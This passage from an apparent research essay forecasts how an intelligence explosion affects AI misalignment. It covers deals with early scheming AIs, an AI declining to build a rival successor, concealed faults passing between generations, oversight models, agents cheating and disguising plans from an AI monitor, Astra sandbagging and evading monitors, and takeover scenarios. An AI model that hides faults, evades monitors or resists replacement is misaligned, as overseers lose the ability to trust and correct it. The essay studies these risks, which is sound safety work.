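The values for waiting ignore the small risk of discovery over two weeks and any loss if the successor fails. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of being paid does better to accept the deal than to wait if q is below about 21 per cent. If the agent is only 50 per cent sure, q must be below about 6 per cent. The loss from failure can be enough to rule out an unlikely attempt, since an attempt with a 2 per cent chance of success is now worse than doing nothing.

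How many points the compensation is worth depends on the AI's goals. An AI that wants as many resources as possible might value a tenth of the world's resources at 10 points. One that wants something modest, such as better treatment of animals, might value much smaller compensation far more highly.

### Deals with early misaligned AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, proposes offering such deals to AIs that are too weak to take over themselves. It opens with a fictional AI, CoCo-Q, which has fully automated software engineering at an AI company by March 2028. CoCo-Q is misaligned and sabotages safety research when it can, but it never sees a good enough chance to seize power. In December the company starts using CoCo-R, which can automate all AI research, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. CoCo-Q gains nothing from the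 takeover unless CoCo-R happens to share its goals or chooses to reward it.

A deal might have benefited both CoCo-Q and the company. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage and disclose any security holes it knew about. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its word.

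Redwood Research expects an early schemer to have poor alternatives to cooperating with people. A company could vary the training data between generations so that a successor is less likely to share the schemer's goals. The successor also can't agree to a trade before it exists, whereas people already exist and can negotiate openly. And if the company failed to align the present AI, that AI will probably struggle to align its own successor, especially in secret.

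The main obstacle to deals between developers and AIs is that an AI may not trust the offer. Developers often test AIs in invented situations, so an AI has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. Developers can also teach a model false facts by training it on made-up documents. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a related result with a formal model in which halting the AI leaves both sides worse off, and a credible promise would avoid that loss. In that model, an AI that hides its abilities isn't necessarily misaligned, so forecasters shouldn't assume that every AI doing so is waiting for power.

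Researchers have suggested several ways to make an offer credible. An AI that does AI research has to know how well AIs can be deceived, so it could judge which evidence would be too hard to fake. A company could pay at once and irreversibly, because an AI that can't own property or go to court has little reason to rely on a payment years away. The company could also instruct every AI to negotiate as though it were misaligned, so that entering talks wouldn't reveal whether an AI actually was.

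Checking whether the AI keeps its side of the bargain is harder. People can often verify evidence of past sabotage easily, but not a promise to avoid seizing power or to do honest work on questions they can't judge. Buying evidence is therefore the most practical deal. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that even this could backfire, because an AI offered $5,000 for each proof of past scheming might scheme in order to sell the proof. In the same article, the law professor Peter Salib warns that if an AI exposes itself, its developer may modify it or keep it out of use.

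The same article describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of misleading the experimenters, and in some cases also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the offer more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money had no more effect than a chance to raise the objection with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment shows that an offer can change a model's behaviour, but gives little evidence that payment is the reason.

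An intelligence explosion gives an early AI more reason to accept a deal, since it will soon be replaced, but it gives people less time to offer one. If takeoff is very fast, one model may be so well controlled that a deal is unnecessary, while the next is already so powerful that people can't offer it enough to secure its cooperation. If progress is gradual, a company could build a record of keeping small promises. If a successor were due in two weeks, the company would probably have to rely on terms and a foundation it had already set up.

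### An AI that declines to build its successor

The calculations so far treat the successor's arrival as fixed. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI might refuse to build one. People fear AIs more capable than themselves because such systems may have different goals and compete with them for resources. An AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor, unless it knew how to align that successor.

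Giving a successor the original training goal would not guarantee that it shared the current AI's goals, because a system can learn a goal that only coincided with the rewarded one during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was sensible. When the experimenters provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Likewise, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal, while a successor with the same rewards might come to value casting it, so each would have reason to oppose putting the other in charge.

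Whether an AI refuses to build a better AI depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: building one, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the result. An AI that recognises the danger first will not build any successors. If it can build successors first, it will keep building better ones until it recognises the danger, then pause. If it can align them before it has reason to stop, it will continue as far as it can. Salib thinks AIs will most likely recognise the danger first and learn alignment last, so he predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

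Even if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a successor, the company may be able to give the job to the hundredth. Salib replies to this objection that AIs may be better than people at cooperating to avoid a race to build successors. But a developer can retrain or replace an AI that refuses. Claude already does much of the work on Anthropic's next models, so widespread refusal would be a clear break from present behaviour.

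Another objection is that some improvements needn't change an AI's goals. For example, more efficient software lets a company run more copies of the same model. Salib answers that copies can compete if each one's goal refers to itself, such as maximising the amount of metal that it bends. He also thinks improved hardware would require factories that people could notice, but this answer is weaker for a software explosion, in which the company already owns the chips. Salib also rejects the suggestion that an AI could improve itself gradually and turn back if its goals began to change, arguing that the changed AI would no longer want to turn back.

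His argument is more convincing as a reason to expect conflict between AI generations than as a forecast of a plateau. An agent that fears its successor might secretly do poor work on it, or readily report a fault in the successor's safety tests. Reporting the fault would also help people and make a deal easier to reach.

### Whether AIs would reason in this way

An AI may not have stable goals on which to base such a calculation. Carlsmith lists confusion about goal-directedness as one of the most likely ways the whole alignment debate could be misguided, because the debate relies so much on imaginary agents that maximise a single quantity. A real network may have a mix of habits and impulses that lead it to pursue different things in different situations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a scorer worked, a goal that concerned their current task rather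 than power several generations later.

Readers of the essay on goal decay disagreed about how much this matters. One expected some AIs to break out early and others to wait, whether or not it was rational. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave quite rationally. The first replied that an AI that understands the world well may still make poor decisions about its own future values, because training may not have selected for making them well. This is a good reason to expect AIs to behave differently from one another. Some would then make hopeless attempts to break out, which could give people an early warning.

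This objection may be weaker against deals than against scheming. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that an AI only has to act as though it can make a deal. An AI doesn't need lasting goals to hand over checkable evidence in a single conversation, though it does need them for a promise that has to bind thousands of copies over months.

To predict how much concealment will increase, a forecaster can estimate what share of agents respond to deadlines. If one in five does, and an intelligence explosion doubles the rate of concealment among those agents, the overall rate rises by only a fifth, assuming all agents start at the same rate. Testers could look for the effect by giving identical agents different replacement dates and comparing how often they omit a faulty result. Agents that suspected a test might hide the difference, so finding no effect would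 be weak evidence that there is none.

### Whether a weaker AI would try to seize power

The other objection is that even if AIs have goals, taking over is not the obvious way to pursue them. Few people ever consider conquering the world, and an AI weaker than everyone else combined would do better to look for options that don't require a risky fight. The goal decay essay's author largely agreed, adding that takeover is much less attractive to an AI that isn't very likely to succeed.

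*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses a related argument by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin that gathering extreme power doesn't generally serve a goal better than gathering a moderate amount. The paper still treats takeover as a serious risk. According to the paper, a similar sceptical argument by Gallow mostly concerns single decisions, while the dangerous cases are likely to involve sequences of them. This matters for an agent that is waiting, since a little power now may be valuable because of the choices it allows later.

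How ambitious an AI's goal is can determine whether it acts. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that wants at least one paperclip. If the first could make only a dozen in training, it might accept terrible odds for a chance at 10^70. The second can meet its goal with the dozen it makes now, so it gains almost nothing from conquering a galaxy. For an AI with the second kind of goal, acting is unattractive under any of the three background assumptions.

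The objection is strongest if a weak AI stays weak. During an intelligence explosion, an AI too weak to defeat its developer in March could have a successor strong enough to do so by June, so weakness would be a reason to wait rather than to give up.

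## What happens to goals and oversight when AIs build their successors

When AIs do most of the work of building the next AI, their dispositions help determine what that AI is like. Whether an agent gains by waiting depends on how likely its successor is to share its goals. Developers face the same uncertainty, because a candid agent may have a successor that isn't candid.

### How a disposition passes to a successor

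An AI can influence its successor by producing the training data, designing the training or judging the results. In *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) imagines a company where AIs do most of this work. Its system, Agent-3, does the work of human engineers ten times faster, and 200,000 copies of it carry out AI research. The company usually trains old models further instead of training new ones from scratch. The training data include logs of earlier versions doing research, and AIs grade the tasks that a program can't check. About 95 per cent of the research effort goes into making the AIs better at these tasks.

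An error can enter at any of these points without anyone planning it. Suppose the agent from the running example leaves the faulty result out of its report. If that report goes into the training logs, the successor learns from an example of concealment. An AI grader that favours tidy reports will score that report higher than a candid one. And if the agent also chooses the successor's safety tests, it may not include one that would expose the habit.

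Errors in automated research persist when the people and agents checking it share the same blind spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that such research could look convincing and still contain a critical error that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that the successor was safe, and would have no reason to stop. The paper argues that this could happen even without sabotage by a scheming agent, and it sets aside the case in which researchers know they have failed to align the successor.

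To catch such an error, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. This could be a test the agent has never seen, an audit by an unrelated model, or a person comparing the report with the log.

### Ten generations

Suppose each generation passes on the intended disposition, here candour about faults, with probability p. The chance that it survives n generations is pⁿ. The probabilities below are invented.

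| Chance of passing it on | Share of failures caught and fixed | Chance it survives ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 60% |
| 99% | None | 90% |
| 95% | Half | 78% |

In the last row, fixing half of the failures reduces the risk from 5 to 2.5 per cent per generation.

The calculation assumes that each generation's risk is independent of the others and that a lost disposition never returns. Real generations would have a lot in common. If all ten used one training method that either worked every time or failed every time, the chance that all ten succeeded would be 95 per cent rather than 60. However, AIs trained in the same way might all overlook the same failure. A lost disposition might also return. If each generation had a 20 per cent chance of restoring it, the tenth would have an 81 per cent chance of having it, and over further generations that chance would settle at 80 per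 cent instead of falling towards zero.

The formula depends on the number of generations, so ten generations carry the same risk whether they take a year or a decade. But a company that builds ten generations a year takes the 5 per cent risk ten times in the first year, compared with once for a company that replaces its AI annually. Faster replacement also leaves less time to correct failures. At ten generations a year, each lasts about five weeks, which is shorter than the six-week wait for METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. If people can fix half of the failures in a year but only a tenth in five weeks, the disposition has a 78 per cent chance of surviving ten generations at the slower pace and a 63 per cent chance at the faster one. This difference would disappear if AIs found and fixed failures as quickly as they built successors.

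### Which goals the successors might have

In the example so far, a disposition is either kept or lost. Kokotajlo's supplement lists six possibilities for what an AI trained like Agent-3 might pursue instead of what its developer intended. Here is how each applies to the faulty test.

| What the AI pursues | What it would probably do with the faulty test | Effect of rapid self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
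| The written specification of its goals | Report the fault, if the specification requires honesty | Less time to check that training worked |
| What its developers intended | Report the fault even if the specification has a gap | Less time to check that training worked |
| A distorted version of either | Write a misleading report and regard it as honest | More likely, as AIs take over the grading |
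| Reward, or whatever would earn it | Hide the fault if the grader would miss it | Little direct effect |
| Proxies that went with reward, such as knowledge or power | Hide the fault if disclosure threatens the proxy | More likely, because proxies are hard to notice |
| Something else, such as an ideology of its own | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the six requires an intelligence explosion, because each follows from how training shapes a model. The argument for the first is that the written specification plays a prominent part in training, but graders make mistakes, so training may reward an AI more for appearing honest than for being honest. *AI 2027* adds that a company can't confirm whether an AI has internalised its specification, only that the AI seems to be following it so far.

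Developers' intentions are even further removed from training than the written specification is. Hundreds of employees may want different things, while a grader can at least read the specification. Kokotajlo therefore sees reasons to expect an AI to follow the specification where it conflicts with what developers intended.

In his example of distortion, an AI is trained on a specification that requires it to act in humanity's best interests, and it concludes that slower AI development would be better for humanity. If it stops work to complain, it finishes fewer tasks, and the company will probably treat the complaint as a bug and keep training. Training therefore favours an AI that believes whatever is convenient for the company. In much the same way, an agent could come to believe that the faulty test didn't matter.

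The argument for expecting an AI to pursue reward is that an AI with any other goal will sometimes score lower, and training will then change it. But few people or organisations pursue reward so single-mindedly, and it isn't clear what such an AI would do after training ended. Expecting an AI to pursue a proxy avoids this difficulty, since many goals could have produced high scores in training. But the intended goal could have too, so it remains unclear why training would produce a proxy instead.

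An AI might also combine goals, either by balancing several at once or by following different ones in different situations. The second case is especially hard to forecast, because an AI that is candid whenever a person is involved could pass every test and still hide faults from an AI reviewer.

The list first describes what training would produce if nobody intervened. On the forum version, *What goals will AIs have?*, a reader objected that researchers watch how their models turn out and change the training. The reader thought researchers would often notice an AI gaming its rewards and companies would want to fix this, but they might miss a drive for power and have less incentive to correct it. The person who replied at first called this a separate question, then conceded that separating the two was too simple. Speed could matter mainly by limiting this correction. If a new generation arrives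 before researchers have studied the last one, the uncorrected outcome becomes more likely.

One participant in the same discussion expected AIs to become capable enough to lock in their goals, probably within a few years. Another doubted that goals would stay fixed and thought competition would favour AIs that try to survive. If lock-in is possible and each generation of AIs quickly builds the next, it could happen after humans have had only a few chances to correct the AIs' goals.

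### How much work people would have to supervise

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated that 10,000 automated researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would write about 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people, each reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would average about 10⁸ words a day. The agents would therefore write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read.

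OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations suggests that Lermen's writing rate is too high for present systems. At that rate, the agents OpenAI ran would have written enough to occupy one full-time reader for more than 70,000 years, roughly 15 to 20 times as long as Pistillo and colleagues estimated for the actual run. Even if Lermen's rate is 20 times too high, the agents would still write several hundred times as much as a thousand people could read.

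The gap would also grow. Worldwide computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and if the number of agents grew with it, Lermen's ratio would rise from 10,000 in September 2026 to about a million four years later. Seven doublings of software efficiency would have a similar effect without any new chips, and in an intelligence explosion those doublings could take much less than four years.

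Reviewers can estimate how often a common fault occurs from a random sample, but a sample of one document in 10,000 will almost certainly miss any particular omission. People would have to rely on AIs to select or summarise the important parts. Lermen points out that developing a trustworthy AI overseer is one of the unsolved problems of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. People also tend to stop double-checking an automated process after it has been right several times.

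### A model of oversight and capability

AIs can work on monitoring as well as evade it, so the volume of work doesn't determine who gets ahead. David Johnston of EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a mathematical model of the contest. He divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee AI and tends to produce successors that do the same, while uncooperative labour tends to produce successors that are harder to oversee and correct. He estimates that about 5 per cent is uncooperative today, from rates of deception and sabotage that OpenAI and Google DeepMind found in their models. In words, his equations work like this:

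- The uncooperative share of AI labour moves towards its share of new AI labour.
- New uncooperative labour comes partly from accidents, which Johnston calls leakage and puts at 6.2 per cent of what people and cooperative AIs produce. The rest comes from uncooperative labour reproducing itself. Fixes for known problems remove some of both.
- People and cooperative AIs improve monitoring. Uncooperative AIs find ways around it, and the growth of automation makes monitoring harder even when no AI is trying to evade it.
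- Monitors detect a larger fraction of misbehaviour when monitoring grows faster than the ways around it. That fraction is about half at present, and fixes cover about 28 per cent of all misbehaviour.

By Johnston's central estimates, the uncooperative share of AI labour is steady now but starts to climb once human labour becomes negligible, because human work no longer dilutes the labour that reproduces itself. There are now about 500 units of human labour for every 100 units of AI labour, 5 of which are uncooperative. In one step, leakage produces 37 uncooperative units and the existing 5 reproduce themselves. Fixes remove 28 per cent of these 42, leaving about 30 out of some 590 new units, so the share stays at 5 per cent. When human labour is negligible, leakage produces only about 6 uncooperative units for every 100 units of AI labour, and the existing 5 still reproduce themselves. After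 fixes, nearly 8 remain out of about 98, which raises the share to about 8 per cent.

On the central estimates, it passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much as people, and eventually settles around 25 per cent. Johnston treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk, though he calls the exact line somewhat arbitrary. When he varied the uncertain values, 35 per cent of simulated futures stayed below 10 per cent. Halving the leakage, roughly tripling the monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast would each keep the central case below 10 per cent.

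Monitoring would give some warning. When AI labour matched human labour, observed misbehaviour was no higher than today in some of the simulated futures. Of these, 60 per cent stayed below 10 per cent in the long run, compared with 29 per cent of the others. But for every good path, Johnston found a bad one with almost the same observed rate, so a low rate can't guarantee safety.

Johnston finds that the speed of takeoff affects when the uncooperative share of AI labour reaches each level, but not the sequence of levels it passes through. Faster takeoff multiplies the production of cooperative labour, uncooperative labour and monitoring by the same factor, which cancels out when progress is measured by the growth of AI labour instead of by the calendar.

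This result follows from assumptions, not from evidence about real takeoffs. Johnston notes that a source of monitoring difficulty tied to calendar time would bring speed back into the equations. Human review could well have a similar effect, because boards, regulators and outside investigators don't work ten times as fast when AI does. EleutherAI's result is therefore most useful as a conditional claim: if oversight speeds up as much as capability does, an explosion doesn't by itself make loss of control more likely. Arguing otherwise would require specifying which part of oversight would fall behind.

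The percentages deserve less confidence. The model assumes that all misbehaviour is passed on to successors, which Johnston says isn't true today. If only a tenth were passed on, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5 per cent. He also holds leakage constant, so his model would miss a sudden rise in leakage as AIs became more capable.

### AIs that do alignment research

An experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives one reason to think oversight could keep pace. AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and flattering agreement with users. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, and apply it to a small open model for about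 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on several public tests, and the agents could learn from each other's results.

The best-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through invented scenarios to provoke misbehaviour.

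The team also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. The result is good evidence that agents can search through methods cheaply, but not that they have better ideas than people.

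A smaller trial comes closer to AIs building their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent for alignment on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had been optimising for Petri, so the score may overstate the improvement. The team also didn't test whether the gains in any of its experiments would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a real successor would undergo.

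Monitors confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI overseer that reviewed alignment research proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might succeed.

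Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research because capability is easier to score. The experiment weakens this argument because it shows that agents can make progress on alignment when someone has already built a good test. If reviewers built a test for the concealment of faulty results, agents could probably train models to do it less. But agents would have nothing to optimise for a failure that nobody has identified yet, and a failure that appears only after days of work would be slow to study. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment might improve more slowly than capability for these reasons.

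### When to hand decisions to AIs

If AIs do the alignment research, people eventually have to decide what else to trust them with. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing over almost everything, including strategic decisions and the alignment of later systems. It argues that developers should defer only to AIs slightly more capable than the job requires, and only if those AIs aren't scheming and do good work even where people can't check it. Less capable AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. They would still be fast, since AIs about as capable as the best human experts might run at more than 30 times human speed.

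The hope is that a good enough first AI would make its successor better aligned and wiser, and that each successor would do the same. The essay calls this the Basin of Good Deference. In the ten-generation example, the risk of losing the disposition would then fall over time. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each generation, the disposition has a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten. If successors instead become harder to align and the risk grows by a fifth each time, the chance is 24 per cent. The first handover carries the same 5 per cent risk in both cases, so a forecaster also needs evidence about whether the risk is rising or falling.

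Staying in the basin takes time, so the company needs enough of a lead over its rivals for its AIs to work on safety without falling behind. Redwood Research puts the chance of success above 90 per cent with a lead of about a month, provided the first handover goes well. That condition excludes much of the danger, and the essay mostly assumes that someone else has solved scheming. It also warns that a rushed handover would carry huge risks and that more time for safety work beforehand would be much better. An explosion makes this harder, because a company that spends an extra month testing its AI may use up the month's lead that the AI would need afterwards.

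### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

A company can't judge whether its AIs are trustworthy if it can no longer see how they reason. OpenAI's September 2026 finding that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol is an early sign of this. The decrease appeared across answers of most lengths, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI calling it "substantial".

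*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that the tests measured what information a monitor needs to catch Astra misbehaving. Some tests encouraged Astra to evade the monitor and others did not. When OpenAI encouraged evasion, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages inside innocent-looking text. These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI's other tests suggest it would do so less often than Sol.

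Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow an AI's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo raised this concern with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. AIs doing AI research could make the same design choice for efficiency, and in an intelligence explosion they might do so before people had agreed on any standard.

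Companies can also examine a model's internal activity. According to Lermen, Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model recognised a test in 29 per cent of transcripts, but this recognition appeared in its written reasoning in only about 1 per cent. Such methods might replace some of what monitors lose, if the methods keep working on each new design.

Better alignment can also make up for weaker monitoring, at least in the ten-generation example. With a 5 per cent risk and half of the failures caught and fixed, the disposition had a 78 per cent chance of surviving. If monitors caught only a quarter of the failures, that chance would fall to 68 per cent, but if the risk also fell to 3 per cent, it would be 80 per cent. The developer would still find it harder to tell whether the disposition had survived, because monitors would miss a larger share of the failures.

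## One leading AI or many: how speed changes the form of misbehaviour

The pace of progress affects how far the leading AI is ahead of others, and therefore whether a misaligned AI is more likely to act alone or to compete with many others. If other companies' AIs are nearly as capable, an agent that hides a fault from its own company may still have to get past them.

### What a three-month lead is worth

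Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If research runs ten times faster at both companies and the leader stays three months ahead, its AI will be ahead by thirty months of progress at today's pace. That is roughly the gap between the best models of spring 2024 and those of autumn 2026, and a 2024 model would be poor at auditing a 2026 one.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used similar reasoning to argue that one project could gain the ability to take over the world (a decisive strategic advantage) even without a sudden jump in AI. He thought a 30-year technological lead had probably been enough for this since the Industrial Revolution. If AI sped up progress 10 to 100 times, a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and companies often have leads of that size.

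He withdrew the argument in 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The thirty-month figure applies only if, like these cars, each company relies on its own progress. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries that everyone can use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance grows slightly, while the gap in time shrinks a great deal. In the extreme case, where the companies share everything they discover from now on, the leader stays ahead by three months of today's progress, which a rival working ten times as fast can cover in about nine days.

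The value of a lead therefore depends on whether ideas also spread faster when research speeds up. If everything in society ran ten times faster, keeping a three-month lead would be as hard as keeping a thirty-month lead today. But the trade, leaks and job changes that spread ideas depend on people, who won't speed up as much as AI research. For this reason, Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, expect a faster takeoff to make a single dominant AI more likely, though they are highly uncertain how much more likely.

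### What narrows or widens the gap

A company that keeps its best AI secret instead of selling it gives up revenue, and a rival that does sell could use the money to catch up. Secrets also leak through departing staff and spies. A stolen copy of the leader's model would close the gap at once, but the thief would have to keep improving it. At ten times today's pace, a model copied a month ago is behind by as much progress as now takes ten months.

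A shortage of chips could help either the leader or its rivals. If AI researchers can't make up for a lack of computing power, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implied, a leader with better software still has to wait for its experiments to run, so rivals with as many chips stay close. But a leader that can buy more chips than anyone else may pull further ahead.

Governments can also favour either one leading AI or many. Kokotajlo notes in his review that large companies often lobby for rules that keep competitors out. *AI 2040*, a later proposal by Kokotajlo and others that he discussed with Lawfare, has the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to prevent a race. This transparency would make a secret lead harder to keep.

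Nobody knows how large a lead an AI or its developer would need to take over. If it has to overpower everyone else, it probably needs a large share of the world's wealth, weapons or computing power. But much less may be enough, since Hitler controlled only a tiny fraction of the world's resources in 1920. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He imagined it winning control of the US government through lobbying and activism rather than force.

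Several AIs aren't necessarily safer than one. *The polarity problem* considers a case where each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If there are ten AGIs and the risks are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is aligned, but almost no chance that all ten are. The extra AIs improve safety only if one aligned AI can protect people from the other nine, or if the misaligned ones restrain each other. If all ten were trained the same way, they may well all be aligned or all be misaligned.

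### Seven takeover scenarios and their warning signs

Clarke and Martin compared seven well-known scenarios in which AIs with goals that people wouldn't want end up making the most important decisions about the future. They sorted the scenarios by whether AI capability jumps suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and how the goals went wrong. The goals can go wrong through outer misalignment, where training rewards the wrong thing and the AI learns to pursue it, or through inner misalignment, where the AI acquires a different goal from the one that training rewards. The last column below adds what an observer would probably notice first.

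| Scenario | Speed | AIs that take over | Misalignment | Likely signs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | Outer or inner | Good behaviour, then a sudden move |
| Flash economy | Jump over several months | Several | Outer | An economic boom and growing dependence on AI |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer | Good statistics and a vague sense that something is wrong |
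| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer | Scandals, each followed by a repair |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Outer | Rising output at people's obvious expense |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner | Helpful AIs, with occasional serious failures |
| Soft takeoff with one winner | Fast, without a jump | One | Outer or inner | One project buying more chips and sharing less |

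When one AI jumps ahead, people outside the company that built it might see nothing unusual, because the economy and other AIs have hardly changed. Any warning would have to come from inside the company, for example from a rapid rise in test scores or reasoning that monitors can no longer follow. Good behaviour would be weak evidence that the AI is safe, since an AI hiding its goals would also behave well.

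A fast takeoff can still produce several leading AIs if the key advances spread quickly, as in the "flash economy" scenario that the researcher Andrew Critch described. In his story, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth and space between them to avoid conflict. Many people receive free housing and food in the first year, and by the second they depend on the AIs completely. The AIs maximise production and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Observers would see the AIs' power growing but would take it for prosperity.

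In most of the gradual scenarios, people see failures and respond to them. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* includes a factory that colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. People add sensors and change the AIs' rewards, which works until the AIs can control what the sensors show. An agent that leaves a faulty result out of a safety report would be an early case of the same problem. Clarke and Martin expect such accidents to be more common when the training goal is further from what people want. However, if the AIs running the factory and the audit planned far ahead, they might foresee that people would discover the fraud. They might then behave well until they were more powerful, so a period without visible failures would be weak evidence of safety.

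Anyone forecasting a gradual takeover also has to explain why people would keep using AIs that have visibly failed. The usual explanation is that a company or country that stops would fall behind its competitors. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emissions remain a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. A forecast of sudden takeover doesn't require this explanation, but it does require an AI that could defeat everyone from a weak starting position.

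Researchers had no clear favourite among these scenarios in a survey that Clarke and Martin cite. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, participants gave an average probability of 16 per cent to a single superintelligence as the cause, 18 per cent to the first part of *What failure looks like* and 16 per cent to the second. War and misuse received 26 per cent. The survey is five years old and measures opinion, but it is a reason not to treat the sudden takeover as the standard case.

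### Christiano's gradual case

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes one failure that ends with a "whimper" and another that ends with a "bang". The first arises because trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short period, such as reducing reported crime, but much less well for goals such as preventing crime that nobody reports. As AIs take over more of society's work, the measurements become a worse guide to what people care about. For example, police systems improve their figures by suppressing complaints, and advisers convince investors that their money is changing the world when it isn't.

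People can correct these problems for a while. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for them to work out, so AIs take over that job too, and again pursue something easy to measure. Many people sense that something is wrong, but they are also getting richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that humans have lost control. This can happen without any of the AIs seeking power.

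In the second failure, some AIs scheme by performing well in training. Rewarding AIs that seem trustworthy can then favour those that are best at seeming trustworthy. Christiano sees some hope in the fact that developers build AIs through many small changes, since an AI might acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to pretend.

The influence-seeking AIs behave usefully while people can still remove them. Their incentives change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, after which people can't get rid of the AIs. People could also lose control quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that their automated forces ignore it. Smaller failures may come first, such as an automated company that steals its customers' money. But *What failure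 looks like* warns that a society which handles small failures well may never experience the medium-sized failure that would persuade it to act.

Christiano considers both failures worse when progress is fast, though he would worry even if people had several years. In a fast enough takeoff, AI has no time to spread through society, but he expects essentially the same problems to arise inside one AI company. Under gradual change, the agent's report on the faulty safety test would be one of many misleading documents in businesses and public bodies. In an intelligence explosion, the report would influence which AI comes next, and few outsiders would see it.

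More time to respond helps only while people can still change course. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AIs. By then they would have no other way to get it done, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that opposed going back.

### Whether a smooth takeoff could still end badly

The LessWrong writer Raemon argues that even a smooth takeoff would probably end in disaster. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) optimistically assumes that the first superintelligent AIs are fairly kind, that experiments on weaker AIs give useful guidance about stronger ones, and that defences stop any AI that tries to race ahead. But it also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority can set rules for every AI. Raemon guesses that most biological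 humans would then die, or die out, within about 10 to 80 years.

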